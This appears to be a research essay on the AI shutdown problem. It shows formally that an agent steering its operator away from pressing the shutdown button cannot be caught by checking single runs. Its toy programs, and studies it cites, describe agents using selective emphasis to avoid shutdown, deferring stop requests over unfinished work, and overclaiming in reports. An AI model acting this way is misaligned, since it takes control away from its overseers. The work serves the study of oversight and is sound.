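# Shutdown-button manipulation as a hyperproperty rather than a trace property of programs

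## Runs, systems and the shutdown button

In AI safety research, the shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that its operators can reliably switch off. An agent here is a program that acts over many steps in pursuit of a goal, and the usual model gives it a shutdown button. The agent must halt when someone presses the button. It must also leave the decision to press the button to its operators, so it must not hide the button or talk them out of using it.

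These two demands differ in logical form, though most statements of the problem treat them as alike. An inspector can tell whether an agent halted after a press by looking at one execution of the program. It is harder to tell from one execution whether the agent influenced the press, because influence suggests a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In computer science, a trace property is a requirement that each execution meets or fails by itself. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, coined the word hyperproperty for a requirement on the whole set of a program's executions. Their concern was computer security, where "never write to the network after reading a file" is a trace property and "let secret inputs make no difference to what the public sees" is a hyperproperty.

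### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its standard form in *Corrigibility*, their term for an agent's willingness to cooperate with correction. They chose the button as a toy model of corrigibility and did not plan to put buttons on real machines. In the model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which they did and takes a final action, which may be to shut down. Most of the difficulty arises because the first action can change the probability of a press.

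The agent picks whatever maximises the expected value of a utility function U, a numerical score over outcomes. The programmers have written down a first attempt at their own goals, U_N, which they do not fully trust. Soares and colleagues ask for a U that meets at least five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
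3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

An example with invented numbers shows why the agent should be forbidden from causing a press as well as from preventing one. Suppose an honest opening action leads to a press half the time and scores 10 when no press comes. A deceptive action takes some effort, so it scores only 9 without a press, but it cuts the chance of a press to one in ten. If shutting down scores 0, honesty has an expected value of 5 and deception 8.1, so the agent deceives. The obvious fix is to reward the agent for shutting down. But if shutting down scores 20, the agent does better by goading the programmers into pressing the button. Goading also scores 9 without a press,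 but it has a nine-in-ten chance of causing one, so its expected value is 18.9, against 15 for honesty. If shutting down scores 10, the honest action has a higher expected value than either alternative.

Soares and colleagues tried to hold that balance automatically by compensating the agent for whatever it would lose in a shutdown. But this compensation can give the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can expect 5 if it just watches the coin, but 10 if it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. This is because the compensation makes a shutdown worth as much as the outcomes in which nobody presses the button, and those are now all heads. None of the proposals they examined met all five desiderata.

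Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, uses a shorter version. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause a press, and should otherwise pursue goals competently. Without the competence requirement, a program that does nothing would qualify. Thornley contrasts such agents with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know about its off-switch and cannot interfere with it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. For an agent that can interfere, Thornley models a choice between three actions, Leave, Prevent and Cause, which differ only in the probability of a press. Under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably choose Prevent, and one that prefers it pressed will choose Cause.

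Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on an agent causing its own button to be pressed, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. Thorstad also doubts that existing arguments show the problem to be hard in the catastrophic cases that motivate it. That dispute is about how often agents will resist shutdown and how much that matters, so it doesn't affect the logical form of the demands.

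Other work also distinguishes obeying a shutdown request from not influencing whether it is made. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, imagine a chatbot whose training rewards long conversations. It can steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it can wait for the request and then open a new chat window. They define obedience as shutting down with probability 1 when an intervention sets the request to "shut down". Their condition for the other half of control is vigilance, which means that the human requests shutdown whenever, given the information available, stopping the agent has higher expected utility than letting it continue. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a rulebook for the company's working model, Claude, includes both requirements. Claude is not to undermine legitimate overseers' ability to shut it down, and it is not to deceive or manipulate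 them.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded work sessions and scored the responses of seven models in 63,000 trials. Across three collections of software work, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of trials. But the experimenters always send the request, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge.

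### Runs and systems

A run is the sequence of states that one execution passes through. Clarkson and Schneider call this a trace.

The states have to cover more than the program, because a log of the agent's internal workings alone could leave out the button press. Halpern and O'Neill's *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* uses a global state, a list of each agent's own state and the state of the environment, meaning everything else that is relevant. A run assigns a global state to every moment, so here it includes the button's position and whatever the operator has received from the agent.

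Runs are formally infinite. If an execution stops, Clarkson and Schneider repeat its last state forever, so an agent that halts at the fourth state has a run whose states are identical from the fourth onwards. This convention lets the same definitions cover executions that stop and executions that don't.

A system is a set of runs, here all the runs that a program can produce in a given environment. The definition does not specify where the runs come from, but Halpern and O'Neill remark that, in practice, the interesting systems are those whose runs come from a simple set of rules, such as a program or a communication protocol. With a shutdown button, the runs depend on two sets of rules, the agent's program and the way the operator decides when to press, so the same program can have quite different runs under a different operator.

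### Three programs and one operator

The running example is new and small enough to check by hand. An agent has done some work for an operator, and the work either has a fault (f = 1) or doesn't (f = 0). The agent also has its own task, which is either finished (g = 0) or unfinished (g = 1). The operator cannot see g. It has no bearing on whether the work is sound, and it should make no difference to whether anyone shuts the agent down.

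The agent sends the operator a note about the work. If the work has a fault, the note reports it on either the first or the last line, and the remaining lines contain other true remarks. If the work has no fault, the note reports none. The operator reads only the first line and presses the shutdown button exactly when that line reports a fault. The agent halts if the operator presses the button and continues otherwise.

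Three programs differ only in how they arrange the note when there is a fault:

- **First** always lists the fault first.
- **Last** always lists the fault last.
- **Switch** lists the fault first when g = 0 and last when g = 1.

A state in this example records f, g, the note, the position of the button, and whether the agent is active. When Switch starts with f = 1 and g = 0, the first state has no note and the button is up. In the second state, the note has the fault at the top. The button is down in the third state, and the agent is inactive in the fourth, which then repeats. When Switch starts with f = 1 and g = 1, the note has the fault at the bottom. The operator finds nothing alarming on the top line, so the button stays up and the agent remains active forever.

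Since f and g are fixed at the start and everything afterwards is deterministic, each program has exactly four runs with this operator.

| f | g | Run of First | Run of Last | Run of Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no fault to list, no press, carries on | no fault to list, no press, carries on | no fault to list, no press, carries on |
| 0 | 1 | no fault to list, no press, carries on | no fault to list, no press, carries on | no fault to list, no press, carries on |
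| 1 | 0 | fault first, press, halts | fault last, no press, carries on | fault first, press, halts |
| 1 | 1 | fault first, press, halts | fault last, no press, carries on | fault last, no press, carries on |

The notes are more honest than real agents' reports tend to be. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked their final reports against records of what they had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. The example excludes such false claims and omissions by construction, so dishonest reporting cannot be what is wrong with Switch.

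An operator who reads only one line is unrealistic, but order does influence real readers. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, let people without strong views on artificial intelligence search among thirty real, unaltered web pages. One group got the favourable pages first, another got the same pages in reverse order, and a control group got an alternating list. Across the two slanted groups, the number of people who chose the view their ranking favoured rose from 124 before the search to 155 after it.

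The private setting also has a counterpart among the models that Biyani and colleagues tested, some of which gave unfinished work as their reason for not stopping. One of them, Kimi K3, checked that a shutdown request was genuine and then put it off because a completed fix was still "unsubmitted". Those models resisted after the request had come. Switch halts whenever a press comes, like the other two programs, but when its own task is unfinished it arranges the note so that no press comes.

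So Switch seems to steer the operator. When the work is faulty, the agent stays on if it has something left to finish and shuts down if it doesn't. The operator follows one fixed rule throughout and has no idea that the agent's own business affected the outcome. Anthropic counts technically true statements and selective emphasis among the ways of creating a false impression, and many people would say Switch's notes mislead in these ways.

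The other two programs may also be open to criticism. Last is arguably the worst of the three to employ, since its operator never presses the button however bad the work is, but its layout is the same whether or not the agent has anything to lose. First causes a press whenever there is a fault. A strict ban on causing presses would count this against it, which is some support for Thorstad's decision to drop the ban. There is also no equivalent of Thornley's Leave, an action that by definition leaves the button unmanipulated, because a note has to put its lines in some order and neither order is defined as neutral.

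All twelve notes are true, and the agent halts in every run with a press, so neither falsehood nor disobedience sets Switch apart from First and Last. If something else does, either some run of Switch breaks, by itself, a requirement that every run of First and Last meets, or the difference lies only in how the runs of Switch relate to one another.

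## "Halts when pressed" as a property of single runs

The obvious requirement to try on Switch is that an agent halts once its button is down. This is a trace property, which is a set P of acceptable runs. A system T is also a set of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider define T as satisfying P exactly when T ⊆ P. A single run of T outside P therefore shows that the system fails.

### The formula, with and without a deadline

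Write t[i] for state number i of a run t. The requirement comes in two versions, and each must hold for every i:

- HALT: if the button is down in t[i], the agent is off in t[j] for some j ≥ i.
- HALT(k): if the button is down in t[i], the agent is off in t[j] for some j from i to i + k.

The only difference is the deadline of k steps, but it changes what can count as evidence against an agent. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a prefix, meaning a finite opening stretch, that no continuation can turn into a run in P. P is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that makes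 the whole run belong to P.

HALT(k) is a safety property. Every run that violates it has a bad prefix that ends with k + 1 consecutive states in which the button is down and the agent is still active. For k = 1, two such consecutive states violate the property.

HALT is a liveness property. Any finite log of an agent ignoring its button can be extended into a run that satisfies HALT by adding a state in which the agent is off and repeating that state forever, so no finite log can show that an agent has broken HALT. When Kimi K3 put off a shutdown request because its fix was still unsubmitted, it didn't violate HALT, provided it eventually stopped. However, the program may be unable to reach the added state, so someone who reads the code may be able to show that HALT fails even when the log alone is not enough.

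An agent that switched itself off and on again at every other step would satisfy both HALT and HALT(1). Requiring an agent to stay off once it is off would exclude this behavior. This requirement is a safety property, whose bad prefix ends with an inactive state followed by an active one. With it added, HALT(k) is still a safety property, but HALT is neither a safety nor a liveness property. Such mixtures are common, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

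Deadlines in seconds also depend on how the model treats time. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observes that a response within a fixed time behaves much like a safety property because time keeps moving. But if a model lets an agent take infinitely many steps, each half as long as the last, the clock may never reach the deadline, and the agent can keep acting without ever being late.

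### Proving the deadline from the code

A safety property can be proved without listing any runs. In Lamport's terms, an assertion about the state is invariant if it is true throughout every execution. To prove this, one checks that the assertion is true at the start and that every possible step preserves it. Lamport's first example was a buffer with room for b messages, where the number of messages must stay between 0 and b.

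HALT(k) is about the distance between two states, so as stated it isn't an invariant, which is an assertion about a single state. But Lamport (2024) notes in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that adding variables to a program can turn any safety property into an invariant. For a deadline like HALT(k), a counter is enough.

Suppose an agent repeatedly does m units of work, one per step, and then spends a step checking the button. If the button is down, the agent switches off. Otherwise it starts the next m units. A variable r holds the number of units left before the next check. The operator may press the button during any step, and it then stays down. The added counter c is 0 until the button goes down and rises by 1 with each step the agent takes after that.

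The goal is to prove that c never exceeds m while the agent is active. This is true, but the step-by-step check fails on it because the check has to cover every state that satisfies the assertion, including unreachable ones. In one such unreachable state, c and r both equal m, so the agent would go on working and c would reach m + 1. The check succeeds with the stronger assertion that c + r ≤ m whenever the button is down and the agent is active.

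1. At the start the button is up, so there is nothing to check.
2. If the operator presses during a step, then c is 0 after that step and r is at most m.
3. If the agent does a unit of work with the button down, c rises by 1 and r falls by 1, so the sum stays the same.
4. If the agent looks and finds the button down, it switches off, and the assertion no longer applies.

Since r is never negative, c is at most m while the agent is active. The agent is therefore off within m + 1 steps of the press, which is HALT(m + 1). The slowest case is a press that arrives just after the agent has looked at the button and gone back to work. The same check would expose a common kind of mistake, in which a programmer later lets the agent accept urgent jobs in mid-loop. Adding units to r without looking at the button could push c + r above m.

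HALT without a deadline is a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, show that proving liveness takes a variant function as well as an invariant. A variant function is a quantity, such as a whole number, that falls with each step until the required event has happened. Suppose the agent picks the length of each job and may pick any whole number. After a press, r still falls by 1 at each step until the agent looks at the button and switches off, so every run satisfies HALT. But there is no k for which every run satisfies HALT(k), because the agent may have just started a job longer than k steps when the button is pressed.

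Many engineers would not accept that agent. *From Liveness to Promptness* says that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound" that they haven't specified, and it extends temporal logic, the usual language for such formulas, to express this reading. It follows from the definitions that "some bound covers all the runs" is not a trace property. For each n, consider a system whose only run has the agent halting n steps after the press. Each of these systems has a bound, so an equivalent trace property would have to contain all of their runs. It would then also accept the system that combines those runs, which has no bound. The requirement to halt is therefore a hyperproperty if the engineer wants a common deadline but doesn't specify it. If the engineer specifies a deadline k, the requirement is HALT(k), which is an ordinary safety property.

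### Passing without a press

In the running example, the agent looks at the button as soon as the operator has decided, so the deadline can be k = 1. In the three runs with a press, the agent is off one state after the button goes down. The other nine runs also satisfy HALT(1), because the button stays up and the condition never applies, so all three programs pass.

All four runs of Last are among those nine. Suppose someone deletes Last's halting routine, so that it would keep working with the button down. Its runs with this operator stay the same because the operator never presses the button. The two versions of Last are then the same system, so no trace property or hyperproperty of that system can distinguish them.

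Verification engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. In *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) illustrate it with the requirement that an acknowledgment follow every request, which holds for any system that never gets a request. They cite IBM's Haifa laboratory as finding that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The environment controls the requests in their example, whereas in Last the agent's own note prevents the request.

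We can test whether a program satisfies a formula like this one vacuously by replacing the part that may have no effect with "false" and checking again. HALT(1) then becomes "the button is never down". Last satisfies this too, so its original pass was vacuous, but First and Switch fail it, so their original passes were not.

But a single press anywhere in the system is enough to pass the vacuity test. For example, a version of Switch could have a halting routine that works only when g = 0, meaning the agent's own task is finished. Switch's operator never presses the button when g = 1, so this version also has exactly the same runs as the original. It therefore passes both HALT(1) and the vacuity test, even though it would ignore the button whenever its task was unfinished.

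Part of the trouble is that the model rules out presses that a real operator could make. Lamport (1995), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, recommends proving that a model allows the events that the system cannot prevent, such as a user pressing the q key. For the button, this means proving that at every point of every run, some continuation contains a press. The running example fails this check because the operator's rule excludes a press once Last has put the fault at the bottom of its note. Linear-time temporal logic cannot express the check, because its formulas are true or false of one run at a time, and whether a press was possible depends on which other runs the system contains.

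### Two readings of obedience

Carey and Everitt's definitions separate the damaged programs from the intact ones. H = 0 means a request to shut down, and S = 0 means a shutdown. An agent is obedient on distribution if P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. In a small system where every run has nonzero probability, this means that no run has a press without a shutdown. Full obedience, which they call "obedience", requires P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The intervention do(H = 0) replaces the function that normally determines the request with the constant 0, so the requirement also covers circumstances in which the human would never have asked.

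Full obedience implies obedience on distribution, because forcing a request that was coming anyway changes nothing. The converse fails, as the running example shows if f and g are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

| Program | P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) | P(S = 0 given do(H = 0)) |
|---|---|---|
| First, Last or Switch, intact | 0 | 1 |
| Last without its halting routine | 0 | 0 |
| Switch with a routine that works only when g = 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

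The stricter reading still checks runs one at a time and uses the same formula, but on a larger set of runs. For each of the four combinations of f and g, it adds a run in which the button is stipulated to go down, whatever the note looks like. Last without its halting routine then has four extra runs, each containing two consecutive states with the button down and the agent active, which is the bad prefix of HALT(1). The altered Switch has two such runs. The intact programs still pass. If the model leaves these runs out, passing HALT(1) establishes obedience only on distribution.

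The proof for the looping agent covers the stricter reading. It allows a press during any step and assumes nothing about the operator's reasons, so it holds for forced presses too. Shutdown drills also use forced presses. In the ShutdownMod trials, the experimenters sent every request themselves, which amounts to forcing H = 0, so the results are evidence about full obedience in the situations the trials sampled.

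Carey and Everitt argue that presses that never occur still matter, because people may change their minds or their habits. If the operator in the example starts reading notes to the end, they will press Last's button whenever the work has a fault, and the version without a halting routine will keep running. An intervention overrides whatever rule the human follows, so full obedience survives a change of rule, but a program that is obedient only on distribution may stop being obedient.

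The distinction also matters for training. Carey and Everitt could show only that the compensation scheme that Soares and colleagues studied produces obedience on distribution, even under favourable assumptions. In a variant called causal indifference, the agent plans as if the shutdown request were set by fiat, ignoring its own influence on whether the request comes. This variant produces full obedience under somewhat different assumptions, including that a fully obedient policy exists.

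Whether a run satisfies HALT(k) depends on what counts as "off". Carey and Everitt define S = 0 to mean that the system and any subagents have shut down, and they distinguish this from the agent's decision to obey. An agent may decide to obey and still fail because it has already started subagents that don't follow instructions. A log that records only whether the main program is active would then show a clean halt. HALT(k) remains a trace property when "off" covers the subagents, but every state must then record what they are doing.

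For some systems, the right final state is unclear. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system running an electricity network, where switching the system off could be dangerous. Ideally, they write, it would stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. A handover takes time, so k has to be large enough to allow for it, and until then an agent that is handing over and one that is stalling may both still be active.

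## Why non-influence on the button cannot be checked run by run

The programs First, Last and Switch all pass HALT(1), so a test of obedience does not distinguish Switch from the other two. The problem with Switch seems to be that its unfinished task changes whether the operator presses the button. Stating this exactly requires a condition on the program's whole set of runs.

### Conditions on whole systems

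A system is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems. A system T satisfies a hyperproperty H exactly when T ∈ H. Clarkson and Schneider presented this definition at a conference in 2008 and published the journal version in 2010. For a trace property P, the test is T ⊆ P, which an inspector can check one run at a time. Whether T ∈ H depends on the whole set of runs, so the same run may be acceptable in one system and unacceptable in another.

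Clarkson and Schneider's example of a service contract shows that a small change in wording can turn a trace property into a hyperproperty that is not a trace property. "In each execution, the mean response time is under a second" is a trace property. "The mean response time over all executions is under a second" is not, because a slow execution is acceptable if enough others are fast. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives an example from outside security. A code for noisy channels works only if any two of its code words differ in at least d places, so the code words cannot be checked one at a time.

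Every trace property P has a corresponding hyperproperty, which Clarkson and Schneider call the lift of P and write [P]. It is the set of all subsets of P. If P contains three runs, [P] consists of the seven systems that satisfy P and the empty set, which does not count as a system. The lift of HALT(1) is the set of all systems in which every run satisfies HALT(1). So non-influence can be checked run by run if and only if it is the lift of some P.

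### From secret inputs to button presses

The security notion closest to non-influence is noninterference. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for a machine that takes commands from several users and shows each user some output. A group of users G does not interfere with a user outside G if, for every sequence of commands, deleting G's commands would not change the output that user sees after the sequence.

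Goguen and Meseguer also apply the definition to sets of commands. If the commands that create, change and delete a certain file do not interfere with a user, and the file does not exist at the start, the machine will always tell that user that there is no such file, whatever anyone else has done. They meant the definition to cover systems with manual components, and even entirely manual ones. This helps with the shutdown button, where the agent's private setting can affect the press only through a person.

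Later definitions compare inputs instead of deleting commands. *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2003) starts from a version in which two executions that differ only in their secret inputs must look the same to an observer who sees only public data. This is clear enough when each input leads to one run. In a program with several threads, however, a scheduler decides which thread runs next, so one input can lead to many runs.

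Zdancewic and Myers show that it is too weak to require only that the same public results be possible whatever the secret is. Their example program runs three assignments in parallel. One sets a public variable to true, another sets it to false, and the third copies a secret bit into it. The variable can end up true or false whatever the secret is, so the program meets this requirement. But if the scheduler tends to run the copying step last, the variable usually ends up equal to the secret.

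They therefore use observational determinism, which they credit to McLean and Roscoe. It requires that any two runs that look alike to the public observer at the start look alike from then on. The system may still make arbitrary internal choices, provided that the observer can't see any effect of them.

For the button, the private setting g takes the place of the secret input, the fault f takes the place of the public input, and the record of the button's position takes the place of the public output. The application is new, but the resulting condition has the form of observational determinism:

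- **Button noninterference:** for all runs t and t′ of the system, if f is the same in t and t′, then the button has the same position in t[i] and t′[i] for every i.

HyperLTL, a temporal logic with quantifiers over runs (surveyed by Finkbeiner), can express non-influence on the button as ∀π ∀π′. (f_π ↔ f_π′) → **G** (b_π ↔ b_π′), where b means "the button is down" and **G** means "at every moment".

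This definition does not count the agent's note as public output, so an agent can reveal g there without affecting the button. Suppose a program always lists the fault first but orders the other true remarks according to g. An observer who saw the whole note could work out g, so the program would fail a secrecy requirement. But the operator reads only the first line and presses the button in the same cases whatever the value of g, so the program satisfies button noninterference.

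Button noninterference has to compare button positions at every step, which the security definition does not do. As Clarkson and Schneider describe it, Zdancewic and Myers's comparison of runs ignores repeated states and treats two visible histories as equivalent if one is a prefix of the other. The definition therefore does not detect whether a program terminates. Zdancewic and Myers follow common practice in ignoring that leak, which reveals one bit on average. But whether the operator presses the button is also one bit, and it is the one that matters here. When f = 1, the button histories of Switch are "up, then down" for g = 0 and just "up" for g = 1. The shorter history is a prefix of the longer, so Switch would pass under the relaxed comparison.

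Under the strict comparison, First and Last satisfy button noninterference, because g makes no difference to the press in either program. Switch violates it at f = 1, where the operator presses only if g = 0.

### No trace property does the same job

Suppose there were a trace property P equivalent to button noninterference, so that a system satisfied one exactly when it satisfied the other.

1. First satisfies button noninterference, so all four of its runs are in P.
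2. Last satisfies it too, so all four of its runs are in P.
3. When f = 0, the runs of Switch are runs of both First and Last. When f = 1 and g = 0, the run of Switch is a run of First. When f = 1 and g = 1, it is a run of Last. So all four runs of Switch are in P.
4. Switch therefore satisfies P. But Switch violates button noninterference, so P is not equivalent to it after all.

The argument holds whether P is a safety property, a liveness property or a set of runs that no computer could recognise. It also holds whatever the purpose of P, so Switch satisfies every trace property that First and Last both satisfy, including HALT(1).

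An even shorter proof uses systems with a single run. Such a system satisfies button noninterference trivially, because its run can only be compared with itself. P would therefore have to contain every run, and so every system would satisfy P. But one could fairly object that no real program has only one run, because f and g vary regardless of what the programmer does. The longer proof avoids this objection because First, Last and Switch are complete programs that face the same four situations and the same operator.

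If every run of T₁ and every run of T₂ is in P, then every run of the combined system T₁ ∪ T₂ is in P, so lifted trace properties are closed under union. Button noninterference is not closed under union, because First and Last both satisfy it but their union contains the pair of runs that makes Switch violate it. Krebs, Meier and colleagues (2017) state in *Team Semantics for the Specification and Verification of Hyperproperties* that a requirement on sets of runs can be checked one run at a time exactly when it is closed under both subsets and unions.

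A requirement can be checked run by run if it is closed under subsets and unions. Let P be the set of runs that would be acceptable as the only run of a system. If a system is acceptable, closure under subsets makes each of its runs acceptable alone, so the system lies inside P. Conversely, any system inside P is a union of acceptable one-run systems, so closure under unions makes it acceptable. Button noninterference satisfies the subset condition, because removing runs cannot create a disagreement between the remaining runs.

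The union-closure test has to cover infinite unions. *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (2020) defines union closure for any collection of sets of runs, whereas Krebs and colleagues' definition combines only two sets at a time. The difference matters for the requirement that all runs halt by some unspecified common deadline. This requirement is not a trace property, but it passes the test for pairs, because if two systems each have a deadline, all their runs halt by the later one. It fails only for infinite collections. Two systems are enough to show that button noninterference is not closed under union.

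Security researchers reached the same conclusion about information flow well before anyone used the word hyperproperty. McLean, in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, showed that a family of information-flow requirements falls outside Alpern and Schneider's classification into safety and liveness. Le Guernic, Banerjee and colleagues, in *Automata-based Confidentiality Monitoring*, give a pair of programs much like Last and Switch. The first sets x to 1 if a secret h is true and otherwise does nothing. The second tests h and does nothing in either case. When h is false, both programs execute the same commands, but the final value of x depends on h only in the first.

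The leaking program's other run also matches a run of a harmless program. When h is true, the leaking program behaves just like a harmless program that tests h and sets x to 1 in either case. Without this second match, a run-by-run check might have caught the leaking program by that run. As with Switch, its two runs match those of two different harmless programs.

### Checking the notes instead

Truthfulness is a trace property, but checking the notes for false statements would not catch Switch, because every note in the example is true. A more refined test of honesty would also miss Switch if it evaluated each run separately and accepted both First and Last.

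Ashby (1956) argues in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that the information in a message depends on the set of messages it comes from. In his example, two soldiers are prisoners in different countries, and the wife of each receives the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoners choose between reports of good and bad health, while the other allows only this one message, so only the first prisoner's wife learns anything about her husband's health. Likewise, when Last puts a fault at the bottom of its note, the position carries no information about g, because Last puts every fault there, whereas the same note from Switch reveals that g = 1.

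A stricter rule can be checked run by run. Let TOP be the requirement that whenever the work has a fault, the note reports it on the first line. TOP is a safety property, and its bad prefix ends as soon as a note appears with the fault lower down. With the operator in the example, every program that satisfies TOP gets a press exactly when f = 1, so it also satisfies button noninterference. Switch fails TOP. An engineer could enforce TOP while the agent is working by holding back any note that breaks it.

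But TOP also rejects Last, which satisfies button noninterference. Some engineers would welcome that, and whether Last's layout is itself manipulative depends on what it is compared with. Even so, TOP is a stronger requirement than button noninterference, which it stands in for. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider found this pattern in a large class of security mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor observes one execution and can enforce only safety properties. Monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stronger policy that implies its absence. Schneider warns that this policy may forbid harmless executions and, in the extreme case, forbids all executions.

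To guarantee button noninterference, a trace rule must settle in advance whether the button is pressed for each value of f. If the rule allowed two runs with the same f and different presses, some program could produce both, obeying the rule while violating the condition. In the example, the operator never presses when f = 0, so only f = 1 leaves a choice. The rule must either require a press there, as TOP does, which rejects Last, or forbid one, which rejects First.

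Settling the outcome in advance becomes harder as the reports become richer. Suppose the work can have a serious fault and a trivial one at the same time, and the operator presses only if the first line reports the serious one. A rule that requires the report to begin with a fault would let the agent choose which fault, and that choice could depend on g. The engineer could also require the serious fault to come before the trivial one, but the agent might still choose between a blunt and a soothing description of it. If the operator responds to the tone, the rule has to fix the tone too. The rule has to constrain every feature of the report that affects the press, or at least limit the agent to options that the operator treats the same way.

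### The two runs that show the violation

Though no single run can show that Switch violates button noninterference, two finite runs can. Both start with a fault in the work, and three states of each are enough:

| State | Switch with f = 1 and g = 0 | Switch with f = 1 and g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no note yet, button up | no note yet, button up |
| 2 | fault on the first line, button up | fault on the last line, button up |
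| 3 | button down | button up |

The two runs have the same f but different button positions in the third state, whatever happens afterwards. Adding more runs to the system doesn't help, because the condition covers every pair of runs, including this one.

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty with evidence of this kind hypersafety. The definition extends that of a safety property from single runs to whole systems. Each system that violates a hypersafety property has a finite set of finite prefixes, rather than a single bad prefix, and any system with runs that extend all of these prefixes also violates the property. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) informally describes such a violation as one that finitely many runs can explain by their finite interaction.

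If the set never needs more than k members, the hyperproperty is k-safety. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the lifts of ordinary safety properties. For larger k, Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that stores a secret in k shares and must not reveal all of them across its executions. Each execution could reveal one share without harm, so it might take k executions to show that the whole secret has been revealed.

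Button noninterference is a 2-safety hyperproperty. If a system violates it, two of the system's runs have the same f but different button positions at some step i. Cutting both runs off just after step i gives two finite prefixes, and every system with runs that extend both prefixes also violates the condition. The condition is not 1-safety, because every 1-safety hyperproperty is the lift of a trace property, and the union proof shows that this condition is not.

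This makes it easier to refute than many other hyperproperties. For example, no finite collection of finite logs can refute the requirement that all runs halt within some common deadline, because the logs could come from a system in which the agent switches off right after each one ends, and that system would have a common deadline. A limit on mean response time over all executions is similar, since enough quick responses in later executions can bring any average down. Generalized noninterference, which requires certain further runs to exist, also lies outside hypersafety.

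Clarkson and Schneider imagine an observer who gathers such evidence by watching an execution for a while, pressing a reset button, and watching another, eventually collecting a finite set of partial runs. To catch Switch, the observer needs two executions with a fault in the work, one with the agent's task finished and one with it unfinished. Watching Switch a thousand times with its task unfinished would give no evidence against it, because all those runs are also runs of Last.

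### Putting the other run into the state

Someone may object that the result depends on a narrow definition of state. Clarkson and Schneider do not restrict what a state can contain, and they themselves store, for example, the probabilities of moving to other states. If a state can contain facts about what might have happened, perhaps it can also contain what would have happened to the button under the other value of g.

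Non-influence on the button can be checked run by run on a different system, where it becomes a trace property. Each state of this doubled system is a pair of states, one from each of two runs of the original program. The requirement is that if the two halves of a run agree on f, they agree on the button's position in every state. This is a safety property of the doubled system, and every run of doubled First and doubled Last satisfies it. Switch has four runs, so doubled Switch has sixteen. The halves agree on f in eight of these, and two of those eight break the requirement. Both combine the original run where f = 1 and g = 0 with the one where f = 1 and g = 1, in opposite orders.

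Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same construction, known as self-composition, works for every k-safety hyperproperty, with k copies of the system side by side. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022) notes that verification based on self-composition is well developed for conditions that use only universal quantifiers over runs.

The doubling is consistent with the union proof, which relied on each run of Switch belonging to First or to Last. Each offending pair combines a run of First with a run of Last. Doubling First or Last alone only pairs runs of the same program, so it never produces these mixed pairs. A trace property of doubled systems can therefore accept First and Last but reject Switch.

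Even with the doubling, an ordinary log is not sufficient. When the agent works for the operator, only one half of a pair takes place, and someone has to supply the other half by running the program again or by analysing its code. Suppose the agent's log had an extra column for the button's position under the other value of g. An inspector could then check each log alone, but only if the entries in that column were right. A version of Switch that always copied the actual position into the column would pass. To verify the entries, the inspector would again need to know what happens in another run.

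Le Guernic and colleagues take the missing information from the program's code. Their monitor follows a single execution, but it has partial access to the source and accounts for branches the program did not take. It keeps a list of variables whose values might have differed if the secret inputs had been different. In Switch, g is on the list from the start. When the work has a fault, the program tests g to choose a layout, so the monitor adds the note to its list. It then sends a fixed default message in place of the note. The operator receives the same message for both values of g, and the difference in presses disappears.

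When f = 1 and g = 1, Last's note has the same text as Switch's, but the monitor lets Last's through because Last never tests g. The monitor would also replace the note of a program that tested g and then wrote the same note whatever the value of g, even though that program satisfies button noninterference.

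## Non-influence belongs to the program together with its operator

Switch violates button noninterference when its operator reads only the first line of a note. If the operator read the whole note and pressed the button for a fault anywhere in it, the layout would make no difference, and the same code would satisfy the condition. So the verdict on a program depends on whether the operator is part of the system.

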